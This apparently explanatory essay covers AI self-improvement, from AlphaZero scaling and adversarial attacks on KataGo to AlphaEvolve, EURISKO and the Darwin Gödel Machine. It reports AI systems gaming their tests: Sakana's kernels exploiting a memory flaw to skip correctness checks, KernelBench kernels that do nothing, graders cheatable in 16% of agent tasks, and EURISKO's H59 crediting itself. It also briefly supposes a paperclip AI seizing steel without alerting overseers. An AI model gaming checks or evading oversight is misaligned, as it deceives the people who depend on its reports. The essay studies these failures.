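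On every board, strength followed an S-shaped curve. It did not rise until training had used a minimum amount of computing power, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase and levelled off at perfect play. The curves had no sudden jumps that might indicate a key insight. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

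A program that trains on fixed hardware can use more computation only by training for longer. If Jones's middle stretch applied to such a program, it would gain 500 points between the first day of training and the tenth, and another 500 by the hundredth. A self-play program could therefore seem to stall while it was still improving.

As with chess programs, the returns look better when measured in odds of winning than in Elo points. Jones found that a player with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two games in three, so doubling the power doubles the odds of winning. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws also has a two-thirds chance of winning. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence, but one possible explanation is that more training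 simply gives a player more strategies to choose from.

The levelling off at the top does not depend on the unit of measurement. Jones's best 9 × 9 players were on a par with MoHex, and more training could not have raised their results against it. Training a player to near-perfect play on that board took a little under three hours on a single graphics card. The computing power needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size. If that pattern continued to a 19 × 19 board, far beyond the sizes Jones tested, perfect play would need about 280 million times as much computing power as on 9 × 9.

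### When a game is solved

In Hex, Jones could compare the players with a perfect one. For larger games, this requires a solution, a proof of what happens when both sides play perfectly. A weak solution gives the result from the starting position and a strategy that guarantees it, while a strong solution does this for every position. Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers in 2007, and *Othello is Solved* (2023) announced a weak solution of Othello. Both solutions give a draw. Connect Four, Nine Men's Morris and several other games are also solved.

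Like the perfect player of noughts and crosses, a program that follows a drawing strategy for checkers can only draw against a perfect opponent. It might still learn to set more traps for weaker players, who make mistakes. (Some algorithms have a ceiling of the same kind, where a proof rules out anything faster.)

Othello was solved by a search that proved the result by ruling out alternatives. Winning millions of games against oneself is not such a proof, and nobody has one for full-sized Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers have proved answers to some local fights. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 computer-solved problems about whether a group of stones can escape capture. Even 9 × 9 Go still produces surprises. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) compares new computer-generated opening books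 with those of 2024 and reports that most of the main lines stayed the same, but the evaluations of some variations changed sharply.

### Losing to a bad player

Self-play programs also have flaws that don't show up in their ratings. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, by a method much like AlphaZero's. The adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own side of the games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

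The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary played Go badly, but it led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

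Human amateurs can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because they put all players in a single order. A rising rating therefore shows that a program is beating more of the opponents in its pool, not that it is approaching perfect play.

People can use the trick too. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose.

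Searching more positions helped KataGo only partly. When it searched ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program using a slightly different version of the attack.

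Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developers' own, which by then had been running for longer and covered more positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind most chatbots. Newly trained adversaries defeated all three.

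FAR.AI, the research group behind much of this work, gives further win rates in *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
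| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds, same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | *Iterated adversarial training* |
| After nine rounds, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

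*Win rates of adversaries trained against each version of KataGo*

The rows involve different adversaries, some with much more training than others, so they do not form a trend. The defences had some effect, since attackers had to use more computing power for each win, and one attack that worked well at 512 positions almost stopped working at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought that far more training of this kind might eventually mean that exploiting KataGo took too much computing power to be practical.

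But the repairs generalised poorly. Most of the successful new attacks still involved a ring of stones and varied its size or the stones inside it. Those changes make little difference to a human defender, but KataGo had to learn each variant separately. Tseng and colleagues also found a new type of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rules then forbid it to recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. They put the threshold for superhuman play at 64.

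The transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the older type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. A program that only plays opponents that are as strong as it is and judge positions the same way may never have to face certain mistakes. If both sides misjudge a ring of stones, neither will try to exploit the error, and the result of the game will not reveal it. The evaluator in self-play is another copy of the player, so it has the same blind spots. Wang and colleagues were able to find the weakness because their adversary learned to beat KataGo specifically, rather than to play Go well.

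### A human win in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one in a match with a handicap in his favor. Shin began each game with a two-stone advantage, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, values this advantage at about 17 points. It adds that Shin had five hours, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

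After losing the first game badly, Shin avoided complicated fights and protected his early lead. He did not rely on a ring attack. Many observers had expected him to lose, because KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly with the same handicap. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, both less than his head start, so he would probably have lost on even terms. The result gives a rough measure of how far above the best human KataGo plays when nobody is exploiting a blind spot.

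## AlphaEvolve and the search for faster algorithms

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it can edit computer programs, and one of the programs it has improved helps train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. DeepMind published enough figures to estimate roughly how strong this loop is.

### How the system works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for better programs, where a person decides what counts as better. The person supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts the system may change. The person also writes the evaluator, which gives each candidate program one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps.

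1. It draws programs from a store of earlier attempts, one to improve and others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a Gemini model for a change. The model usually answers with a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
3. It makes the edit and runs the evaluator on the result. Easy tests can come first, so that a broken program fails early and costs little.
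4. It adds the new program to the store, together with its scores.

The store favours high-scoring programs but keeps different approaches in use, so that later attempts are not all variations on one idea. DeepMind used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

Novikov and colleagues tested how much each part mattered by removing it. Results got worse when the system always started from the original program instead of from its store of programs, and also when it used only a small language model. The second result matters for recursion because it means a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve. Within a run, the system can also improve the instructions in its own prompts, but the language model, the selection procedure and the evaluator do not change.

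### What it made faster

The result that feeds back into Gemini concerns a kernel, a small routine that a chip runs a huge number of times. This kernel multiplies matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. It cuts large matrices into tiles and works on one tile at a time because the chip's fastest memory cannot hold the whole matrices. Smaller tiles increase the time spent moving data, but tiles that are too large do not fit in that memory. The best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices.

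DeepMind's engineers had written a rule for choosing tile sizes, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one. The search used half of a set of matrix shapes from real workloads, and DeepMind kept the other half to test whether the new rule worked on shapes the search hadn't used. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result | How DeepMind checked it |
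|---|---|---|
| Tile sizes in a kernel for training Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | Timing on real chips, with some matrix shapes held back |
| FlashAttention, a routine at the core of most chatbots | 32% faster in one configuration | Random inputs, then proof by human experts that it was correct for all inputs |
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of all computing capacity recovered | A simulator, then unseen workloads, then measurements in use |
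| An arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Removed some unnecessary bits | Verification by the chip's designers |

*Engineering results that Novikov and colleagues report*

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% from 2025 remains the best measure of how much AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of its own successor.

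### The size of the loop

The kernel became 23% faster but training time fell by only 1%, because the kernel was a small part of the work. If 23% faster means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much per second, it needs about 81% of its former time. That 19% saving shortened training by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. Cutting the kernel's time to zero would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%.

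A training run of 100 days would now take 99. Alternatively, Google could keep the 100 days and do about 1.01% more training (1/0.99 times as much). If Gemini also received its share of the recovered data-centre capacity, the increase would be about 1.7%. The FlashAttention result doesn't add to this increase, because DeepMind optimised FlashAttention for running a finished model rather than training one.

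Nobody has published how much better 1% more training makes Gemini at suggesting edits. In Jones's experiments, Hex players gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, 1% more computing power would add about two points and raise a player's chance of beating its former self from 50% to 50.3%. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the gain from 1% more training would be small at almost any plausible rate.

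A saving can also last without compounding. Google can use the new tile rule in every later training run as long as it keeps similar chips and kernels, but the same rule won't provide a further speedup. Training will keep getting faster only if each round produces a new saving, and progress will accelerate only if the savings grow.

Suppose, generously, that each saving is proportional to how fast training has become. The first saving is 1/100 of the training time, the second is 1/99 of what remains, the third is 1/98, and so on. After *n* rounds, training is 100/(100 − *n*) times as fast as at the start.

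| Rounds completed | One saving of 1%, then none | A new 1% saving every round | Savings that grow with training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 1.010 |
| 5 | 1.010 | 1.052 | 1.053 |
| 10 | 1.010 | 1.106 | 1.111 |
| 20 | 1.010 | 1.223 | 1.250 |
| 50 | 1.010 | 1.653 | 2.000 |

*Training speed as a multiple of the starting speed*

Ten rounds of feedback add almost nothing to what ten unconnected savings would have achieved. The formula in the last column does eventually reach infinity, but only at round 100, which would take fifty years if each round took six months. The engineers would also have to keep finding ever larger savings in a system they had already optimised dozens of times, and no published result suggests that they could.

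Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" in 2025 and said one turn of the loop took months. The saving in engineers' time was larger. They reported that AlphaEvolve optimised the kernel in days, a job that used to take engineers several months. If much of the work on a new model sped up by a similar amount, models would arrive sooner even if training took as long as before.

DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed Gemini's recent gains and more frequent releases to recursive self-improvement, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). He was describing a wider process than AlphaEvolve, in which AI agents run experiments for the next models and control part of the computing power reserved for developing them. He said the lab was still far from a complete loop that could run without people. Google did not disclose how much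 of the progress came from the agents, so outsiders cannot repeat the kernel calculation for this wider process.

### Upper and lower bounds

AlphaEvolve has also searched for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. People now know exactly where part of the limit on improvement at this task lies.

Computer scientists describe the difficulty of a task with two kinds of bound. An upper bound comes from a known procedure. If one takes 100 steps, the task needs at most 100. A lower bound comes from a proof that no procedure, including those nobody has invented yet, can use fewer than a certain number of steps.

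Finding the largest number in a list is a simple example. Going through a list of 100 numbers and keeping the largest so far takes 99 comparisons, which gives an upper bound. Any method must also rule out the other 99 numbers, and each comparison can rule out only one, so 99 is a lower bound too. Since the bounds meet, searching for a method with fewer comparisons is pointless.

The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices needs *n*³ multiplications, or 64 for 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

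Saving one multiplication in 49 makes a bigger difference as matrices get larger. Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) explains that a fast method for small matrices also gives a fast method for large ones. A programmer can divide a huge matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, use the method on the blocks, and then use it again inside each block. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices this way takes about *n*^2.81 steps with Strassen's method and about *n*^2.79 with AlphaEvolve's. Mathematicians wanted to know how low this exponent could go.

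By 2024 researchers had lowered the upper bound on the exponent to about 2.371 using more abstract methods. The exponent cannot be below 2, because any method has to produce all *n*² entries of the answer, and many researchers expected the true value to be exactly 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI settled the question within two months. In early October, an AI-generated proof lowered the upper bound to 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November a second one raised the lower bound to the same value.

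The second proof works by contradiction. It assumes that an algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 exists. Such an algorithm could repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The repeated shrinking would take these networks below the minimum size given by a separate theorem, so the algorithm cannot exist.

OpenAI also proved that, for every *n*, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions are used. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this minimum is about 2.8 million, compared with the billion multiplications the schoolbook method uses. For 4 × 4 matrices it is only 12, so the bound does not rule out a method that uses fewer than AlphaEvolve's 48.

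Self-improvement cannot get past a lower bound. Even if an AI rewrote itself until it was far more intelligent than any person, any method it found for multiplying matrices would still be an algorithm of the type the theorem covers. More intelligence could help it reach the limit sooner.

It could also help the AI change the task to avoid the limit. The theorem concerns exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. An AI might accept approximate answers, use matrices that are mostly zeros, or design a language model that needs fewer multiplications. Similarly, a paperclip factory with no waste left can still increase its output by getting more wire.

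### Do the new methods help in practice?

OpenAI's other result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into its component frequencies. Medical scanners and mobile phones compute it constantly with the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm from 1965 that takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* samples. In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, Maier (2026) explains the new proof that the minimum number of steps is about *n* times the square root of log *n*.

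That minimum applies to linear circuits, the standard theoretical model for this kind of calculation. A linear circuit is a series of gates, each of which multiplies two earlier values by fixed numbers and adds the results. OpenAI proved that every such circuit for the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times *n*√(log *n*) gates. It also proved that circuits can match this growth rate to within an arbitrarily small power of log *n*.

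The largest possible gain over the old algorithm is therefore about the square root of log *n*, ignoring constant factors. For a million samples, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the gain is at most about 4.5. For a billion, the limit is about 5.5, so the algorithm still had some room for improvement after sixty years of use, but not much.

Even that gain is unlikely to make real programs faster. The model does not count the time spent moving data or fetching it from memory, which is most of a real program's running time, and the fixed numbers in the gates may be huge or require extreme precision. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the old algorithm. In October, when OpenAI had found only a slightly faster method, Cook (2026) called it faster in a "VERY theoretical sense" in *Faster Fourier Transform*.

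The exponent for matrix multiplication describes how the work grows as the matrices get larger, but it leaves out a constant factor. Lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would make multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices about three times as fast if the constants were equal, but a method with a lower exponent can easily have a constant thousands of times larger. Maier concludes that the result will not change practical computing.

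AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup came from a new rule for choosing tiles, which reduced the time lost around the kernel's calculations without changing the mathematics. The proved bounds don't cover such losses, but no tile rule can make the chip calculate faster than its circuits allow.

### When the system beats the test

This kind of search finds programs that score well, which is useful only if the score measures the right thing. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a start-up backed by the chip company Nvidia, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which wrote kernels for Nvidia's chips. Like AlphaEvolve, it combined language models with evolutionary search. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes the company's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models.

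Outsiders soon tried the system, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana then admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In a number of cases, the exploit let a kernel skip the correctness check.

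Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes similar tricks in KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks for AI models. One kernel does nothing, but it can pass because the test looks for the output in a part of memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation. Some models wrote a new kernel as instructed but called an existing routine instead of running it.

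Evolutionary search makes such flaws worse. Suppose it produces 1,000 kernels, of which 999 are correct and the fastest of those is 1.3 times as fast as the original. The other kernel does nothing but appears to be 50 times as fast. The system will rank it first and show it to the language model as an example to build on, so the next generation will contain more kernels that do nothing. This doesn't require any intention to cheat. A flawed test is often easier to pass than a sound one, and a search that tries enough candidates will tend to find some that pass because of the flaw.

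The problem is common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks that researchers use to test AI agents, and found that leading models could cheat the automatic grader in 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. They propose a loop in which one AI looks for ways to cheat a grader and another repairs it. Repairs to KataGo followed a similar pattern, and new attacks kept appearing. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by AI agents to optimise code, including kernels. It identifies a central way such systems fail, in which the agent raises an easily computed score without improving performance on the real task, and sometimes makes that performance worse.

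DeepMind avoided much of this trouble by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. In the training kernel, it could choose tile sizes but could not alter the multiplication, so a bad choice would slow the kernel without making its output wrong. In the data centres, it could only rank machines that Google's scheduler had already judged suitable for a job. These limits made the results trustworthy and confined the search to a small part of each system.

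### Why cheap checking matters

AlphaEvolve needs to test thousands of candidates, most of which are not improvements. This is practical only if each test is quick, runs without human involvement, and is hard to pass without a real improvement. Novikov and colleagues say their system can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, spread over many machines, but some tests need far more.

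| What one test involves | Time for one test | Time for 1,000 tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a formula | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Timing a kernel | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Training a small model | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Training a large model | 3 months | 250 years |

*Illustrative times for different kinds of test*

Adding machines speeds up a search when each test needs only one machine, but training a single large model can occupy a whole data centre. A search like AlphaEvolve's can therefore work directly on a kernel but not on the complete training recipe for the next Gemini. Researchers can first try changes to the recipe on small models. The evaluator then measures how well each change works on a small model, and a change that helps there may do nothing for a large one.

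Solutions to mathematical problems are among the quickest to check. A computer can verify almost at once whether a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices gives the right formula for every entry. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in which the aim was to construct an object with some measurable property, such as a tight packing of shapes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

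Long proofs used to take a lot of work to check, because a specialist had to read them line by line. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check them instead. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication runs to 111 pages, but people needed to read only a short file stating the theorem to know what the computer had checked. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that Go Check Yourself, a group that audits such results, rebuilt the formal proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs. A blogger rebuilt the formal proof about the Fourier transform on a single Apple computer in about four hours.

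Engineers can use the same kind of check. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (2026), by Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, describes how teams of Gemini agents improved programs for quantum computers, with formal verification to confirm the results. One routine became 290 times as fast, according to らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026). That is a much larger gain than the 23% for Gemini's kernel, perhaps because the quantum routine had much more room for improvement. Engineers had tuned the kernel for years on working hardware, while few people had needed to make the quantum routine fast.

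A test that takes little compute to run can still take a lot of work to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when the system returned a useless result that passed the test. In these cases, people did this part of the improvement process.

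Novikov and colleagues consider the need for an automatic evaluator to be AlphaEvolve's main limitation. In the natural sciences, for example, a computer can simulate only some experiments, and the others take as long as the chemicals or cells require. Where no exact test exists, AlphaEvolve can use a language model to score answers, but the search may then find answers that score well without being good.

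The paperclip scenario requires some abilities that are easy to test and others that are hard. A factory controller could try thousands of settings and keep the one that wastes the least wire, because wasted wire is easy to weigh. An AI could not safely test a plan to take control of the world's steel, and a failed attempt would alert the people who could stop the next one. It might practise persuasion or strategy in simulations, but its progress would depend on how closely the simulated people resembled real ones.

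## Programs that rewrite their own code, from EURISKO to the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve edits programs that people give it, but not its own search procedure. A few systems have been able to edit the code that does the improving, which brings them closer to the popular story of an AI that keeps reprogramming itself. One of the earliest was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University.

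### Rules that work on rules

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program Lenat wrote to explore mathematics. AM started with ideas about sets and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. It progressed from sets to numbers and then to primes, but its later ideas were seldom useful. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributes this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had reached. He therefore made heuristics another subject for EURISKO to study.

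EURISKO stores heuristics the same way it stores concepts such as numbers and spaceships, as lists of labelled properties. One of a heuristic's properties is a score for how useful it has been. Any heuristic that can modify a concept can therefore also modify another heuristic.

In one case, a heuristic that recommended generalising any operation that had often succeeded led EURISKO to generalise a rule called H12. H12 had a quick first check that required several conditions to be true at once, and EURISKO replaced the "and" between them with "or". The new version passed the check much more often but wasn't useful any more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and kept the one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. The program had changed how it would modify itself in future, which an optimising compiler never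 does.

### Two tournament wins

EURISKO's best-known success was in a wargame called Traveller. Each entrant in the game's national tournament had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. The rules were more than 100 pages long. Each ship had about 50 design parameters, so nobody could try every fleet. Tactics mattered little in most battles, and the better-designed fleet won.

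EURISKO simulated battles between fleets and compared each winner with the loser. It turned the differences into design rules, tested those rules against earlier battles and used them to choose its next design changes. Most human entrants in the tournament brought about 20 huge ships, each with one giant weapon. EURISKO settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical tournament battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and its opponent had one.

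EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then removed the oddities in the rules that it had exploited, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

Lenat openly says these were loopholes in the rules, not discoveries about naval design. For example, each hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Kernel-writing systems later exploited loopholes in their tests similarly.

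Lenat also did much of the work of improving EURISKO. The program ran overnight, and each morning he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

Even so, there is some evidence that EURISKO itself got better at making improvements. Many of the specific designs from 1981 were useless in 1982, but most of its general rules about the game still held. One of these rules, that the best choice is usually nearly but not quite extreme, quickly led to a ship that filled a key role in the 1982 fleet. Lenat also reports a more direct comparison, from a simulation of biological evolution. Random mutations produced almost no progress, but progress was rapid once EURISKO's heuristics guided the mutations, for instance by changing an animal's fur, fat and ears together.

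### A rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon had a usefulness score of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat could not at first see why it scored so highly. He then found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, even though it had contributed nothing to the conjecture.

This kind of fault was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard that Lenat wrote into it. He eventually let EURISKO keep changing its heuristics but stopped it from modifying a small part of the program, the core of the system that judged them.

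Another heuristic, written by EURISKO itself, was to delete every heuristic the program had written. EURISKO happened to delete this one among the first, which solved the problem.

EURISKO could also edit its main control loop, the code that chose a topic, a task and a rule to apply. This was the part most like an AI reprogramming itself, and Lenat reports that these edits always caused bugs. He attributed this to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. It did slightly better with smaller pieces of its own code. After finding that one equality test was a faster, stricter version of another, it swapped one for the other throughout its code. Most of the swaps were useless or harmful, but a few were improvements.

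### Why progress ran out

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace much of the programs' success and failure to how they represented ideas. AM expressed each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language closely tied to mathematics. When a definition was only a couple of lines long, a small edit often produced another meaningful concept. As the definitions grew to half a page, most edits produced meaningless code.

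Heuristics were even harder to edit, because many had a condition or an action with more than a page of code. Lenat split them into smaller parts with narrower purposes, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to three, and edits began to work again. But every seven new heuristics needed about one new kind of part. In one project on elementary mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and considered a thousand new concepts. It found 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule about sets or numbers.

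Haase rebuilt the programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and offers a different diagnosis in *Discovery Systems* (1987). Haase argues that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its discoveries to make new ones. AM's most important step was from sets to numbers, which it made with a rule that converted lists of the same length into a standard form. The rule could not find any structure in the standard forms it produced, so AM never used it again.

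Lenat had come to think that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he argues that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a system that knows very little learns very slowly. He estimated that EURISKO knew around ten thousand things and a six-year-old around a billion. By then he had spent several years on CYC, a project in which people typed everyday knowledge into a computer.

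These explanations can all be true, and programmers can now investigate them using the original code. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, by White_Flame, describes how the code turned up in 2023 among Lenat's old Stanford files. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, provides a copy that runs on a modern version of an old Lisp programming environment.

Large language models remove part of the obstacle. They are trained on an enormous amount of text and code, and can make sensible changes to programs far longer than the ones EURISKO could not handle. In a newer system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent uses a language model to edit its own code.

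### An archive of agents that edit themselves

A language model on its own only produces text. Programmers turn it into an agent that can fix software by surrounding it with a scaffold, also called a harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines this as everything around the model, including its instructions, tools, stored memories and the code that determines when to stop. The scaffold is ordinary software, so a coding agent can edit its own scaffold.

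Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this repeatedly. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the new system makes a change and then tests the result. It starts with one simple agent, with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps.

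1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the record of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

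Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on two sets of tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench contains real problems from software projects written in Python, and an agent often has to change several files to fix one problem. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks need only one file. To save money, a new agent first attempted ten tasks and was given more only if it did well. The strongest agents on SWE-bench attempted 200 tasks.

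The system works because its task and its method of self-improvement require the same skill. An agent that gets better at editing code should also get better at editing its own code. This would not be true of most tasks, such as bending wire.

### From 20% to 50%

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20% of the tasks and the best one solved 50%. The best agent did about as well as the top openly available agent that people had designed and others had checked, but worse than the best commercial ones. The run took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees.

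The changes were sensible engineering. The first agent could view or replace only whole files, but a later one could view chosen lines and replace a particular passage. Other changes had the agent attempt a task several times, take its earlier attempts into account, and use a language model to choose the best solution.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38%, but on only 50 tasks. With so few, luck can easily move a score by seven points, and the system had picked the highest scorer from dozens of agents, which favours lucky ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested the first and best agents on all of Polyglot, the first scored 14.2% and the best 30.7%, a gain more than half as large. The main SWE-bench scores may also be somewhat too high, because they come from a sample of tasks that the system used to choose its agents.

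They then tried the agents in settings that had played no part in the search.

| Tested on | Language model | Agent developed on | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
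| Polyglot | Not stated | SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench | Not stated | Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

*Share of tasks solved, as Zhang and colleagues report*

The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one developed on Polyglot, so its new tools were useful beyond the benchmark they were developed on. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker, perhaps because Polyglot tasks rarely require changes to several files. In another run, an agent developed only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well on the other programming languages as one developed on all of them. All of this transfer was between programming tasks, so it is not evidence of skill at persuasion, science or running a business.

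### The language model stayed frozen

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed the language model it ran on. Every agent in the SWE-bench run used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system could give the model better tools and more attempts, but it could not improve the model's knowledge or ability to reason.

The best agent's score rose from 50% to 59.5% when Zhang and colleagues replaced its model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that Anthropic had trained. The system could not have made this change itself, and it added almost a third as many points as 80 rounds of rewriting. The first agent gained nothing from the newer model, so the model helped only when paired with a good scaffold.

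Zhang and colleagues accept that the frozen model limits how much the system can improve. In principle an agent could rewrite the code that trains its model, but they left this for future work because training is expensive. Testing it would take far longer than the few hours each new agent took in their run.

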